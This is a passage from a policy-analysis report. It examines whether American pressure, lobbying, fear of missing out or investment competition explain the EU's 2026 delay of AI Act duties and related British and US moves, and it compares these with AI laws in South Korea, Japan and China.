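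Long-standing domestic opposition counts against a race on the counterfactual test, since these governments did not need an American example to want lighter rules. But it does not rule one out. The D9+ countries failed to stop the AI Act in 2024 but got much of what they wanted from 2025 on, after the Draghi report, a new Commission, a new German government and Trump's return to office. Šitera and Eberle also found that small states sometimes align themselves with an outside power, particularly the United States or China, to put pressure on larger members. American complaints may therefore have helped governments that already agreed with them.

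The D9+ position also has a competitive element. These small, open economies were worried about exports when they first objected to the rules. But they had been worried for years, and no rival's cut to its own rules prompted their objections.

### What each lobby asked for

The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, a third more than two years earlier. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a paper from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), cites this figure from Corporate Europe Observatory. The spending shows that companies took EU rules seriously, but the figure covers every digital law and doesn't measure what the money achieved. Comparing what different groups wanted with what they got is more useful for judging their influence.

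European companies were prominent from the start. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) dates its campaign to early 2025 and its detailed proposals to that June. Most signatories of the July letter used AI or made products containing it, among them Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz. Two European model developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, also signed. General Catalyst, a US venture capital firm, led the initiative, but the companies that signed had obvious reasons of their own to want more time.

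American companies wanted a delay too. They lobbied partly through CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta. The table compares five requests with the law that took effect in July 2026.

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July 2025 letter | Two-year pause for high-risk systems and general-purpose models | 16 or 12 months for high-risk systems; no pause for models |
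| CCIA Europe | Fixed high-risk dates of December 2027 and August 2028; twelve months' grace for marking AI output | Both dates granted; four months' grace |
| Telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA | High-risk duties a year after standards are ready; no registration of exempt systems | Fixed dates; registration kept |
| SMEunited, for small firms | High-risk dates tied to standards and guidance | Fixed dates |
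| Joint letter from business groups, March 2026 | Product laws to govern AI in regulated products | Granted for machinery; possible later for other products |

PISM concludes that the largest American providers lobbied hardest and gained most. Kamath and Teevan instead call the delay to the high-risk rules a demand of European industry. American providers and European industry both asked for that delay, so it doesn't show which account is right. The rest of the outcome fits Kamath and Teevan's account better. American developers would have gained most from a pause in the duties on general-purpose models, but the Commission had already let those duties take effect on schedule in August 2025.

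The shrinking grace period for generative AI also suggests that American developers were not directing the process. A draft from early November would have given systems already on the market a year, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *EU set to water down landmark AI Act after pressure from big* (2025). The Commission's proposal shortened that period for marking AI output, and the final law shortened it again.

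The July letter also contains the clearest appeal to investment competition in the European case. Its signatories wrote that a pause would "send innovators and investors around the world a strong signal" about Europe's seriousness. But they did not threaten to leave, and most of their complaints were about unclear and overlapping rules. The chief executives of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens made a similar case in May 2026, just before negotiators reached the provisional deal described in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Their joint article asked for a simpler AI Act, according to European Business Magazine's *Europe’s Top Tech CEOs Warn Brussels*. Ericsson's *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call*, the text of that article, calls Europe's loss of competitiveness "a crisis largely of our own making".

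### Tariffs and the demands from Washington

The US had the means to coerce the EU. It imposed a 50% tariff on European steel and aluminium in June 2025 and kept it when a trade deal the next month set a 15% tariff on EU goods. The Irish Times explains that the EU accepted a provisional deal in August partly because it feared Trump would start a trade war or cut off intelligence and weapons for Ukraine. The article mentions no promise about the AI Act in that deal. Trump made a new threat after the deal, which Ara describes as a threat of higher tariffs. Euronews lists it among the pressures on the EU to go easier on large technology companies.

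The best evidence that this pressure reached the AI Act comes from the same Irish Times article. Before the Commission proposed to change the Act, Brussels had been in contact with Trump's officials about changing it and other digital laws, according to a senior EU official. Other officials were wary of doing anything that might provoke the White House.

It is less clear that Washington wanted this particular change. On 24 November, five days after the proposal, Lutnick and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met European ministers in Brussels. Lutnick told Bloomberg Television that the United States was talking to the EU about rolling back its technology rules, and that in return "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal" (Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)). He spoke more mildly to reporters afterwards, asking the EU only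 to apply the rules in a more balanced way, not to abolish them (Corlin's *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees to soften digital* (2025)).

Lutnick's demands mainly concerned two other laws. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) stops the largest platforms from abusing their position, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how platforms deal with illegal content and other risks. CEPA, an American think tank, and ECFR both report that Lutnick tied tariff relief on metals to weakening these acts. European Newsroom's *US promises tariff deal on steel for balanced EU digital rules* describes them as the most contested. The Omnibus changed neither act, and the day before it came out, Virkkunen opened three DMA investigations into cloud services.

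Mexico Business News' *US-EU Trade Talks Link Steel Tariffs to EU Tech Rules* reports that she did tell the Americans about the Omnibus, the plan to ease AI and data protection rules, at the November meeting. If delaying the AI Act had been enough to get cheaper steel exports, Lutnick could have accepted it on the spot. According to CEPA, he said it did not go far enough.

ECFR draws a different conclusion from the same meeting. It argues that the Commission was trying to appease Washington, and that the Trump administration takes any concession as a reason to ask for more. This is possible even though the Commission got no reward. The Commission might also have offered concessions on AI to protect the DMA and DSA, which it cared about more, but no published document shows such a plan.

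Commission officials denied American influence throughout. On 7 November Regnier said the concerns about the AI Act came from industry and member states and that a third country could not decide EU law (Bloomberg's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025)). The Commission repeated the denial when it presented the package, according to SpaceDaily. After Lutnick's offer, Teresa Ribera, the vice-president for competition, said the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)) and called his approach blackmail. The Commission would probably say much the same if it had given in, so these statements alone are weak evidence that it did not.

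The EU made choices that are odd for a government trying to satisfy Trump. It kept its requirements for general-purpose models, most of which come from American companies, and gave the AI Office more power over the products that such companies build. It also added the ban on intimate images made without consent, which PISM describes as a direct response to the scandal over Grok, the AI model on Elon Musk's platform X.

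Dependence on the United States does not explain support for the package very well, either. Germany backed the Omnibus and badly wanted relief from the metals tariffs, as its economy minister, Katherina Reiche, made clear at the November meeting. But the most eager supporters, including Sweden and Czechia, had held their position since long before the tariffs. American pressure probably made a delay more attractive to those who already favoured one.

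### Fear of missing out

Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) offers an explanation closer to emulation, arguing that "fear of missing out" on AI drove the Commission to cut protections without a clear idea of what it would gain. It cites von der Leyen's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which she said AI would soon reach human-level reasoning, and a May 2025 speech about a way of life "where AI is everywhere". Sinha's *The Spillover Effects of EU's Digital Deregulation Agenda* (2026) similarly argues that institutional panic led the Commission to mimic Washington and Silicon Valley.

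The missing impact assessment supports this account, since a government that copies a fashion does not weigh the evidence. The speeches support it less. Von der Leyen's forecast, which *European AI FOMO* dismisses as company marketing, looks reasonable given how quickly AI has advanced since then. A government that loosens rules because it correctly expects a technology to matter is not merely following a fashion, although it may still choose the wrong rules.

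It is also hard to identify what the EU copied. Trump revoked an executive order and tried to block state laws, whereas the EU kept its statute, moved some dates and expanded its regulator. The argument is stronger for the unfinished data proposal, from which *European AI FOMO* takes its strongest examples. That proposal would confirm that developers may train AI on personal data without consent where they have a "legitimate interest", and would create a new legal basis for using sensitive data in training. Both changes would directly support AI development.

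Sinha also notes that the Commission proposed comparable packages for defence, the environment, agriculture and labour, all with the same promise to cut administrative costs. AI was one subject in a much wider programme, which fits neither emulation nor an AI race, because American AI policy cannot explain cuts to environmental paperwork.

### Which explanation fits which change

The missing standards best explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties. They would have given the Commission a strong reason to postpone the duties under any US president. The Commission's original plan fits this explanation closely because it tied the start of the duties to the arrival of standards and guidance. The fixed dates in the final law fit it less well and owe more to businesses' wish for certainty. The long campaign by sceptical governments and European companies helps explain why the EU changed the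 law when it could have relied on guidance, and American pressure may have made that choice easier.

The general drive for simplification better explains the weaker AI literacy duty and the lighter rules for small mid-caps. The commissioners had a numerical target for reducing administrative costs, and weakening the literacy duty offered the largest saving in the AI proposal. Concern about European competitiveness inspired that target, but these cuts would do little to attract a frontier laboratory. Machinery received special treatment because European business groups demanded that product laws govern AI in products.

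Competition with the United States and China, together with the fear of missing out, best explains the data proposal. Its rules on training would help developers build models in Europe, which is what the amendments to the AI Act help them with least. Coercion is most plausible as an explanation for the withdrawal of the liability directive, because of the timing, but deadlock among governments explains that withdrawal at least as well. Coercion is a much less plausible explanation for the Omnibus, which left alone the two laws that Lutnick wanted the EU to soften.

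## Whether AI investment responded to regulation

AI investment went overwhelmingly to the United States in 2025, when the US government revoked its main AI order, the UK postponed a promised law and the EU proposed delaying the AI Act. That alone does not amount to a race to the bottom, which requires firms or investors to move because of regulation (*m* in the worked example). The American lead was already large before the EU had an AI law, and most of the evidence on where AI companies build, hire and raise money suggests that AI rules matter much less than access to capital.

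### Where the money went

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts private investment in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* counts only venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a stake. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, reprints the OECD's totals for earlier years. The table is in billions of dollars, and its 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates in the Stanford report.

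| | OECD, 2012–24 total | OECD, 2025 | Stanford, 2024 | Stanford, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 598 | 194 | 110 | 285.9 |
| EU (OECD) or Europe (Stanford) | 73 | 15.8 | 19.5 | 20.9 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 13.8 | – | 5.9 |
| China | 276 | 13.9 | 9.4 | 12.4 |

By the end of 2024, American AI companies had raised about eight times as much venture capital as EU ones. The AI Act's first duties did not apply until February 2025, so compliance costs cannot have created that gap. Investors could have reacted early, after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, but the gap is older than the proposal. From 2012 to 2022, self-driving vehicles and other transport attracted more AI venture capital than any other field, and the OECD finds that 94% of that money went to American and Chinese companies.

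In 2025 the ratio of US to EU AI investment rose to about 12 to one, while the ratio of US to British investment stayed at around 14 or 15 to one in the OECD's figures. Britain had no AI act, but the contrast is weak evidence that the EU's AI Act deterred investors, because three deals made up about half of the British total. Stanford HAI's figures show the US–British ratio rising from about 17 to one over 2013–24 to 48 to one in 2025. China lost more ground than either the EU or Britain in the OECD data, though figures for private investment understate Chinese spending because they leave out state funds.

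Sources disagree on whether European AI investment was growing quickly. Stanford HAI reports a 7% rise in 2025, while *State of AI in Europe* (2026), by the technology investor Prosus, reports a 58% rise to a record $21.8 billion. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that AI venture capital in the 27 EU countries had not risen above its 2021 level.

### Why the dates cannot settle the cause

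The American share of the world's AI venture capital rose after Trump repealed Biden's reporting duty. The Asia Business Daily's *KCCI* (2025) puts the share at 64.4% in 2024, and the OECD puts it at about 75% in 2025. But the five largest deals of 2025 made up roughly a quarter of the world total, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March of that year. Companies of that size had spent very little on the reporting duty, so its repeal is unlikely to have attracted their investors.

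A rise in investment soon after deregulation doesn't show that deregulation caused it, as the 2026 figures illustrate. *AI startups drive Europe's best funding quarter in four years* (Dina, 2026) reports that European start-ups raised $25 billion from July to September, 77% more than a year earlier, and that AI companies took three-quarters of it. The Digital Omnibus, which delayed the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July, but on 2 August the Commission also gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. One of those developers, Mistral, raised €3 billion that quarter, the largest venture round ever for a European company.

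North American funding fell by 35% in the same quarter, just after Washington had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The timing of two very large funding rounds explains the fall better than regulation does. OpenAI had raised $110 billion in the first quarter and Anthropic $65 billion in the second, and neither raised a comparable sum in the third.

Comparisons with the United States have a further problem, because European investment can grow and still fall relative to American investment. On Stanford HAI's figures, European AI investment rose by 7% in 2025 and American investment by 160%. European investment therefore fell by 59% relative to American investment. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that often opposes technology regulation, uses a relative measure in reporting that venture capital for European technology firms has fallen by 26% against the United States since the GDPR.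 That figure may partly reflect the GDPR, but it also includes the effect of everything else that made American technology attractive after 2018.

### What decides where developers go

The European Investment Fund, an EU body that finances smaller firms, asked 538 fund managers in June 2026 to compare conditions for AI in the EU and the United States. Most were based in the EU. The table shows how many thought each condition was worse in the EU (EIF, 2026). "Exits" are the ways investors get their money back, such as a stock-market listing or a takeover.

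| Condition | Worse in the EU | Much worse in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Access to capital | 87% | 45% |
| Exits | 84% | 40% |
| Room to grow | 83% | 38% |
| Regulation | 76% | 41% |
| Computing and infrastructure | 70% | 26% |
| Talent | 48% | 10% |

Regulation ranks fourth in the middle column but second in the last, so the managers who dislike EU rules dislike them strongly. But when managers had to choose their main worry about AI as an investment, only 8% named uncertain regulation, while 47% named the risk that a few global winners would take most of the returns.

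However, a larger 2025 survey by the same fund, which covered technology in general, found little difference between views of EU and US regulation. Of 1,201 managers, 18% rated the EU's regulatory environment as strong and 19% rated the American one as strong (EIF 2025). For access to capital, the figures were 20% for the EU and 73% for the US. Managers' views of EU rules may have worsened within a year, but AI rules probably bother them more than European regulation as a whole.

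Half of the managers in the 2025 survey said American investment in a European company at least occasionally led the company to relocate or focus less on Europe. They thought the main reasons were better markets for exits and the shortage of capital for growing firms. The published reasons do not include regulation, but it may not have been one of the answers managers could choose.

Founders complain about regulation more than investors do. Capital Riesgo's summary of a 2025 survey by the venture capital firm Atomico reports that almost 70% of founders found Europe's rules too restrictive and that regulation was among their most common reasons for relocating. But the main barriers they named were fragmented markets, capital markets and labour rules. In a survey by the EU's public bank, EIB (2025), 62% of European firms also described the EU market as fragmented. Founders who leave because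 each country they hire in has its own labour code are responding to regulation, but delaying the AI Act would not remove their reason for leaving.

Pärson (2026), a partner at the venture firm Northzone, calls blaming Brussels a "reflex" and instead blames European founders' dependence on infrastructure they do not own. The distribution of investment within the United States also fits poorly with the idea that AI developers avoid regulated places. The Next Web (2026) reports that California took $218 billion of American private AI investment in 2025, more than 75% of the total, although it had passed more AI rules than any other state. This is only modest evidence, because California's law on frontier developers did not take effect until January 2026.

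US politics also made the country less attractive to some investors, even as its government was cutting AI rules. In the 2025 survey, the most common reason managers gave for avoiding the United States was its political situation. In an earlier survey that year, also from EIF (2025), several managers saw Europe as the more stable place to invest and expected it to gain skilled people from the United States.

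### What decides where data centres go

A company's choice of country for a data centre depends heavily on electricity. Companies can plan a data centre in months but may wait years for power and permission to use the land, according to a World Economic Forum analysis relayed by HumanXAI (2026). Advanced chips are another constraint. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), by the Spanish research foundation Funcas, reports that the EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and relies on foreign suppliers for high-performance computing.

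The AI Act has little bearing on where companies build data centres, because its duties do not depend on where the servers are. A company that sells a model in Berlin must comply even if it trained the model in Texas, while one that trains a model in Berlin and sells it only in Texas mostly need not. Google announced $6.4 billion of investment in German cloud infrastructure on 11 November 2025, eight days before the Commission proposed to delay the Act, and $40 billion for Texas on 14 November. The Act gives Google no reason to prefer Texas. Governments do compete for data centres, as Macron did in Paris, and they offer power, land, tax relief and faster permits.

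### Delayed and withheld products

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe more often than they have threatened to move. In the best-known cases, the dispute concerned privacy or competition law.

| Product | What happened | Law blamed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Google left the EU out of a wide launch in May 2023 | Google named none; Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions under the GDPR | EU launch in July 2023 |
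| Apple Intelligence | Apple said in June 2024 that it would delay the features in the EU | Digital Markets Act | Reached EU iPhones in spring 2025 |
| Meta's AI assistant | Meta postponed its European launch in June 2024 | GDPR, after the Irish regulator objected to training on users' posts | Limited EU launch in March 2025 |
| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold them from the EU | "Unpredictable" EU regulation; Axios reported that the concern was the GDPR | Meta's 2025 licence still excluded EU companies |

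None of these companies blamed the AI Act, and none of its duties applied when they made these decisions. Three of the four products arrived within about ten months. The Digital Omnibus on AI made only one change to the two laws they did complain about, which was to allow wider use of sensitive data to look for bias.

Smaller developers report delays as well. TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey by ACT, an industry group, in which 58% of EU and British developers said regulation had delayed a launch. The survey put the average loss at between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per firm. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the Act's high-risk duties had not begun, so these delays must largely reflect other laws or preparation for future ones. The research that Smith cited in the British case also suggests this, since companies had delayed or withheld some models in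 Britain too.

A late launch is not lost investment, since the developer's laboratory and staff stay where they were.

### Which rules reward moving

*Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes the usual expectation that international firms will follow EU rules to keep access to the EU market. A company's location does not determine whether the AI Act applies to it, as vctr.media tells Ukrainian developers who assume that the Act does not concern them.

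Suppose a Paris company earns €20 million a year from European customers and spends €1 million complying with the AI Act. If it moves to San Francisco and keeps those customers, it still spends the €1 million, plus the cost of moving. It can avoid the compliance cost only by giving up the €20 million, which it could also do from Paris.

Other rules do reward a move, because they apply to something the company does in a particular place.

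| Rule | What brings a company under it | What moving changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties on models and high-risk systems | Selling or supplying them in the EU | Almost nothing while the company still serves Europe |
| GDPR limits on training data | Being established in the EU, or serving or monitoring people there | May free some training from the law |
| British copyright limits on training | Training in Britain | Training elsewhere avoids them |
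| Planning, energy and environmental rules | Building in the place | Building elsewhere avoids them |
| Labour and company tax rules | Employing people or being based there | Moving staff or headquarters avoids much of them |

A government trying to attract AI developers from its neighbours would gain the most by changing the items in the table's lower rows, but almost all of the EU's enacted changes are in the top row.

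Meta's Llama licence is an odd exception, because it excludes companies whose principal place of business is in the EU but allows Europeans to use finished products that contain the models. A European start-up could therefore gain access by moving its headquarters out of the EU. Meta created that incentive in response to EU law, although the law does not distinguish between companies by where they are based.

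### Threats to leave

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a May 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if the AI Act, then under negotiation, proved too strict. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating there if it could not. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The company announced an office in Dublin that September and later opened others in Paris and Munich. The EU passed the Act with duties on general-purpose models, and in July 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the voluntary code of practice for those models.

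OpenAI was based in San Francisco and had no European headquarters to move, so Altman was threatening only to stop selling in Europe. The warning may still have helped OpenAI bargain over the text, and the company could withdraw it without losing anything.

European start-ups could more literally threaten to leave. ActuIA reports that a survey during the drafting of the Act covered 113 of them, and the newsletter The AI Man reports that 16% were considering either stopping AI work or relocating. That is about 18 companies, answering a hypothetical question about an unfinished law. The figure combines the two options, and only relocation would benefit another country.

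### The case that regulation deters investment

The best evidence comes from the GDPR. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young EU firms with American ones before and after the law took effect in May 2018, and found that investment in the EU firms fell relative to investment in the American ones. This comparison is better than looking only at EU firms before and after the law, because a worldwide boom or slump should affect both groups.

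American investors made 13% fewer deals in the EU, according to Funcas, which cites research by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* Jin and colleagues also found that Americans less often led a funding round or invested alone. A lead investor evaluates the company and organises the other investors, so a start-up that loses one may struggle to raise money from anybody else.

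These studies expose a weakness in the argument that companies cannot escape a law by moving, because investors can still avoid it by choosing where to invest. A European start-up usually has most of its early customers in Europe, so EU rules apply to nearly all of its business, while an American start-up can grow at home first. An investor who wants to avoid the cost of those rules funds the American one, so capital responds to regulation even though no company relocates.

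The burden also falls more heavily on small firms. TechRound notes that a three-person firm selling software to screen job applicants faces the same high-risk requirements as a company with 10,000 employees, and estimates the cost of proving compliance at more than €100,000. Counts of companies that moved would miss founders who decided not to start a company because of that cost. Surveys that rank capital above regulation may wrongly treat the two as separate, since different national rules are one reason European firms grow slowly and attract less capital.

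### The case against

The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the AI Act. It restricts the use of personal data, which most digital businesses need, whereas the Act's heaviest duties apply to certain uses of AI. Funcas reports that American investors' withdrawal eventually eased. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), NBER's summary of work by Jin and colleagues, includes a chart showing that European investors also made fewer deals after the GDPR, in both European and American firms. The law gave them less reason to avoid American firms, so something else was probably affecting European investors at the same time.

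Even if the GDPR's effect carries over to the AI Act in full, it is small compared with the transatlantic gap in AI investment. If the Act cut all European AI investment in 2025 by 13%, as the GDPR cut American deals, Europe would have received about $24 billion without it, instead of $20.9 billion. The United States would still have received twelve times as much as Europe, compared with the actual ratio of almost fourteen.

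Funcas concludes that delaying the Act is unlikely to attract investment in the near term, because Europe lacks scale, and may create uncertainty for firms. The argument about investment is convincing, but the one about uncertainty is less convincing for high-risk systems, because without the delay companies would have faced duties before the standards explaining them were ready.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* goes further and argues that investment flows towards regulated markets. Clear rules may reassure some investors, but the United States' three-quarters share of the world's AI venture capital in a single year counts against the general claim. The evidence better supports a modest negative effect. EU digital rules probably reduced venture capital for European start-ups somewhat, and perhaps noticeably for those building high-risk systems. There is little evidence that AI rules have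 moved a frontier laboratory or a large data centre from one country to another.

### What governments believed

Few governments would have cut AI rules to win investment if they had assumed a modest *m*. Some officials, reportedly including the British ministers who held back a testing law, feared a larger *m*. Funcas sees "deep anxiety" behind the EU's delay and suggests that policymakers probably feared strict early rules would put European firms at a further disadvantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the wider belief that a country must give up oversight to win at AI.

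Neither the UK nor the EU published an estimate of how much investment its AI rules would drive away, so nobody could test that fear against a forecast. The effect on investment since then is just as hard to check. Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026) reported Atomico's latest total for European start-ups in November 2026, four months after the Omnibus took effect. A minister who already believed that lighter rules attract capital could cite the surge and Mistral's record funding round as proof, but the Omnibus had left Mistral's duties as a model developer in place.

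## How the cases compare with each other and with countries that added rules

The table applies the five tests to the main American, British and EU moves.

| Move | Mobility | Aim | Sequence | Content | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US repeal | Leaving would cost far more than reporting | Lead over China; no fear of firms leaving | Promised in December 2023 | Reporting duty on frontier developers | Trump would have done it anyway |
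| US campaign against state laws | Moving is easy, but most laws follow the customer | One national standard, rivalry with China, objections to "ideological bias" | No foreign cut prompted it | Mainly laws on how companies use AI | Probably the same |
| UK renaming | No duty to escape | Security, growth and goodwill in Washington | Three days after Vance's speech; decision date unknown | A name and research on bias | Most of the package likely anyway, the name less so |
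| UK delay | A testing duty would have followed sales | Alignment with Trump, attracting AI companies, later keeping access to models | First missed deadline came after Trump's election | Testing duty on frontier developers | Early delay uncertain; copyright could explain the rest |
| EU Omnibus | Duties follow sales | Lower costs, time for standards, catching up | Simplification predates Trump's return; the delay does not | High-risk duties, while duties on frontier models stayed | Some delay likely, because standards were late |

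### Patterns across the five moves

The EU changed the most law, and its delay will permanently exempt some systems. Trump's repeal ended a reporting duty on a few developers. The campaign against state laws has overridden very little. The British renaming was symbolic apart from the lost work on bias. The British delay did not change companies' duties, but it left the public without a law that Labour had promised.

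The best evidence of competition for investment comes from Britain's delay, where the government had no existing rule to cut. The EU made the largest cut, but other explanations fit it better than competition does. Competition may therefore work mainly by discouraging new rules, as Vogel and Kagan's "political drag" would suggest. Alternatively, the pattern may only reflect which officials talked to journalists.

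Officials in the three places also had different rivals in mind. American officials named China, but they did not name any country that might lure their companies away. The nearest thing to a warning about departures came from Anthropic. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the company said that failing to meet energy needs might force American developers to "relocate overseas" and that authoritarian governments were already courting them. More power stations would address that complaint in a way that repealing Biden's order would not.

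British officials were watching Washington, and EU officials were watching both Washington and Beijing. In the cycle that Radaelli describes, a British or European cut in regulation would have prompted another American one. The American documents do not cite British or European cuts as a reason, so any influence among the three seems to have gone only from the US to the UK and EU.

### South Korea, Japan and China

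If governments were generally cutting AI rules to keep up with each other, other rich countries with AI industries should have felt the same pressure. South Korea and Japan are American allies that want to attract the same developers and data centres as Britain and the EU, and American officials named China as their rival.

The Korean duties in the table are based on *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration. The Japanese entries are based on the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*.

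| | South Korea | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | AI Basic Act | AI Promotion Act | Interim Measures on generative AI, with later additions |
| Start | 22 January 2026 | 4 June 2025 for most provisions | 15 August 2023; labelling rules 1 September 2025; AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law 1 January 2026 |
| Main duties | Tell users when they are dealing with AI; manage the risks of "high-impact" systems; assess and reduce the risks of very large models | Cooperate with government measures | File algorithms, pass security assessments, follow content rules, label AI output |
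| Stated aim | Protect rights and strengthen competitiveness | Be the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI | Master core technologies and prepare for the risks |

South Korea is the hardest of the three to explain as part of a race to weaken rules. Its parliament merged 19 bills into one AI act and passed it on 26 December 2024 with broad support from both sides, according to Choi in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government then had more than a year to postpone the act, and by November 2025 it had seen Trump's repeal and Europe's debate about a delay, but it kept the original start date.

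CSET's English translation of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) shows that South Korea's high-impact AI category covers much the same ground as the EU's high-risk category, including health care, hiring, loans and school assessment. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a representative there. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials described the safety duties on the largest models as a world first. This was an overstatement, since the EU's duties on such models had applied since August 2025 and California's since the start of January 2026. Still, a government competing to have the fewest rules would be unlikely to boast of being the first to regulate.

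The government did soften the act in practice. In its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Ministry of Science and ICT promised to regulate only as far as necessary, to help companies with the cost of compliance, and to impose no fines for at least a year. The minister said the decree would help South Korea become one of the world's top three AI powers. The International Trade Administration reports that the ministry has also generally deferred investigations, except where AI causes serious harm such as loss of life. Korean companies got time to adapt, as European ones did, but their legal duties began on schedule.

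The decree also contains the best Korean evidence of a downward pull. The safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The ministry justified this threshold by citing American practice and advances in the technology, and noted that the EU's was 10²⁵. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models but not Korea's safety duties. Officials compared two foreign thresholds and chose the laxer one, although it came from California's new law and a federal standard that Trump had already revoked.

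Since then South Korea has both promoted and restrained AI. Start-ups complained that the act was vague, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* (2026). The Korean newspaper Edaily reported that amendments requiring public bodies to consider AI products first when buying took effect in July 2026, and that companies still disputed the criteria for high-impact systems.

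In November the national AI committee decided to clarify companies' existing duties before adding new ones, but to legislate quickly if AI misuse endangered life or basic rights and current law was inadequate. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*, also reports that members of parliament had proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's four years. Not all of those bills would regulate companies, but the committee was evidently trying to manage a surge in legislation, whereas a race to deregulate would produce the opposite, a decline in new bills.

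Japan started with a much lighter law. Companies must cooperate with the government, which can investigate and advise them but not punish them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* traces Japan's aim of being the most "AI-friendly country" to a 2024 white paper and calls the act a direct response to low AI adoption and investment there.

Japan repealed nothing, and sources disagree about whether it was following others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says the government favoured strong regulation in early 2024 and changed its mind as major countries came to see strict rules as a barrier to innovation. If so, Japan is one of the clearer cases of a government responding to others, though it could as easily have been emulating them as competing with them. In *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, White & Case sees no major shift from Japan's earlier stance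 and notes that the government set up the study group on the law in July 2024, before Trump's election.

Japan then turned towards compulsory rules. On 11 November 2026 a government working group proposed safety duties for companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of capability, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). A week later it published an outline aimed at models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism. The rules would also cover foreign companies, and penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, 日本時事新聞 reported.

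On 27 November a government panel outlined a draft bill on these lines, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The maximum penalties would be ¥100 million (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals, according to Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026). Parliament has not yet passed the bill. Japan is also still deregulating in other areas. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* describes talks on easing rules that slow the adoption of AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027.

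China had binding rules before any of the 2025 changes, and it has since required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. CERRE (2026), a Brussels think tank, finds that Chinese policy has been consistent since 2017, with strong state control and a growing emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. It argues that American federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model, because Washington now asserts influence over the whole AI industry with the stated aim of beating China, but the resemblance is in state direction of the industry and does not extend to safety rules.

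South Korea did not postpone its act, Japan did not keep its law free of penalties, and China did not relax its security assessments. Each would have done so in a general race to loosen AI rules. But these are only three countries, and others did loosen their rules. In March 2024 India told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable AI models, then settled for disclaimers after AI firms criticized the demand, as Barfield (2025) recounts in *The global race for AI*. India backed down ten months before Trump's repeal.

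Governments could also compete by not enforcing the rules they pass, which a comparison of statutes alone would miss. The newsletter techieray observed in mid-2026 that binding rules on frontier models were arriving faster than enforcement. South Korea's deferred fines fit that description.

### DeepSeek and other common shocks

One possible common shock was the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* puts its training cost at $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, although DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. A cheap Chinese model near the frontier could have led governments in Washington, London and Brussels to see regulation as something they could do without, all at the same time.

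Many of the decisions came before DeepSeek released R1, so the release cannot have caused them. Trump promised the repeal in 2023, Draghi published his report in September 2024, and South Korea passed its act that December. Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan appeared a week before R1, and by then ministers had missed their first deadline for a frontier AI bill. The release could have influenced the renaming of the British institute, the attempted ban on state laws, Japan's act and the EU's delay, all of which came later.

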